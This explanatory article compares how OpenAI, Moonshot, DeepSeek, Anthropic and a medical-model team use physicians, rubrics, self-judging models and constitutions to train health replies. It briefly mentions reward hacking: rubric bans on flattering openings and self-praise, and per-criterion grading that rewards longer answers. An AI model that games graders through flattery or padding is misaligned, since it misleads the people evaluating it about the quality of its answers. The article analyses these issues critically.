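OpenAI relies on automated monitors in live use. They flagged possible factual problems in 71 percent fewer health responses than two months earlier. The monitors give useful warnings, but one that lacks a piece of medical knowledge will miss the same mistake every time. OpenAI doesn't report how often physicians agree with the flags.

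The January announcement cites HealthBench as evidence of the model's quality. A company spokesperson told Becker's (*The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*) that many of the physicians behind ChatGPT Health had also worked on HealthBench. This overlap makes the test more relevant to OpenAI's goals, but a good score may partly reflect this group's preferences, which physicians outside the network might not share.

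### Who writes the criteria used in training

*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives the most detailed public description of a developer's own training criteria. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, the model compares its own answers in pairs using three kinds of rubric. Three core rubrics cover clarity, natural conversation and objectivity. Two prohibitions, meant to prevent reward hacking, ban opening compliments to the user and sentences that explain why the answer is good. Moonshot's data team writes the third kind for particular types of instruction. It also writes "expert-crafted" prompts and rubrics for complicated instructions, but Moonshot doesn't say what the team's members are experts in.

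The critic model first learns from existing preference data, then from tasks with checkable answers during training. Moonshot expects better judgment on the checkable tasks to carry over to subjective ones. This is plausible for spotting a contradiction in an essay, but less so for knowing how to reply to someone with a delusion, since solving mathematics problems teaches a critic little about that.

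Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favour answers that sound confident, because they often penalise phrases such as "this may not be accurate". OpenAI's physicians, by contrast, check whether answers sound too confident. A general rule meant to remove empty disclaimers could therefore train a model to leave out a warning that a physician would require.

DeepSeek has moved gradually from general judgments to criteria for each query. In December 2024, its model judged open-ended answers by taking a vote among several of its own judgments. Six votes raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a test of judges, from 87.0 to 89.6 percent, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The reward model that Liu and colleagues presented in April 2025 was prompted to state criteria specific to the query and a weight for each criterion. The researchers had designed a few example principles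 for it.

By December 2025, DeepSeek was using a separate rubric for each prompt when training on general tasks, according to one sentence in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). It used fixed rules for reasoning and most tasks involving software tools. The company doesn't say whether people or models write the rubrics. Models probably write most of them, because writing so many by hand would be expensive, but that is a guess.

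*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company no longer trains a separate reward model that outputs only a number. Instead, the model in training also acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek says this needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but doesn't say how many or who made them. In the model's technical documentation, DeepSeek (2026) says its research team produces the question-and-answer data for this stage, manually or automatically, and that a small portion may be based on user input. The documentation doesn't mention outside specialists, though some may have taken part.

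Using one model to both write and grade answers saves labour, but if the model has wrongly learned that a 50 kg adult can take the standard dose of acetaminophen, it may write that answer and then approve it. A rubric that states the correct dose would prevent this, so it matters who wrote the rubric, but DeepSeek doesn't disclose that.

### Reasons instead of criteria

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 instead gives the model, Claude, reasons and asks it to judge each case for itself. One of the document's examples is a rule to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations. If Claude learned to follow this rule even when it didn't serve the person, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about meeting that person's needs, and so behave worse in other situations.

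Under the constitution, Claude may likewise give more latitude to someone asking about maximum drug doses if there is good evidence that the person is a doctor, while remembering that people can lie about this. This reasoning helps Claude decide whether to answer and how cautious to be, but Claude has to know the dose already or look it up.

Anthropic says that Claude also uses the constitution to produce training data, including conversations, answers and rankings of answers. One document written by people can therefore shape a very large number of judgments that a model makes about specific cases. Constitutional AI already reduced human work in this way, but the model now has to work out which considerations apply.

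Anthropic consulted outside experts while writing the constitution and expects to seek more advice from specialists in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and other fields. Specialists may also have written Anthropic's separate guidelines on medical and psychological advice, so it is unclear how much case-specific expert work the approach avoids.

OpenAI's approach is less different than it looks, because OpenAI also has a general document, the Model Spec. In October 2025, it revised the document to state more explicitly that the model should respect users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming delusions. The taxonomies and clinicians' ratings add more specific detail. Neither company has published a test of whether detailed guides or explained reasons lead to better replies to people in distress.

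### No version trained without the experts

None of these companies reports training the same model twice, once with expert guidance and once without. The clinicians' ratings in October 2025 compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, which differ in many ways besides the clinicians' contribution. The comparison with the August version of GPT-5 is closer, but OpenAI changed the training, the guides and the tests at the same time. In June 2026, the company credited its progress in health to both more capable models and physicians' work, without trying to separate their effects.

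The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, is more detailed and gives scores after each stage of training. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult cases, training the model to imitate examples added 7.55 points. Reinforcement learning with fixed rubrics added another 12.47, the largest gain of any stage.

Even so, the scores aren't adjusted for length. In a related experiment, the judge either marked every criterion separately or gave one score for the whole rubric. Separate marking led to final answers that were about twice as long and met 89.6 percent of the positive criteria, compared with 72.9 percent under a single score. Part of a gain on a rubric may therefore come from longer answers. Length could also inflate the percentages from companies that don't report how long their answers are.

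OpenAI gives only the relative change for its clinicians' ratings, so a 52 percent fall in undesired replies could mean a fall from 50 percent to 24, or from 5 percent to 2.4. It also has a legal interest in how people see this work. In February 2026, it reported that a court in California would handle several lawsuits about ChatGPT and mental health together, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. The figures may still be accurate, but OpenAI keeps many of these evaluations internal, so outsiders can't repeat them.

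Developers publish almost no cost figures. OpenAI doesn't say how long the 700,000 physician reviews took or what the physicians were paid. At $100 an hour, the reviews would have cost about $1.2 million if each took one minute, or about $5.8 million if each took five. Moonshot and DeepSeek don't say how many hours their own staff spent on rubrics. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate how much expert labour the companies' automated methods have saved.
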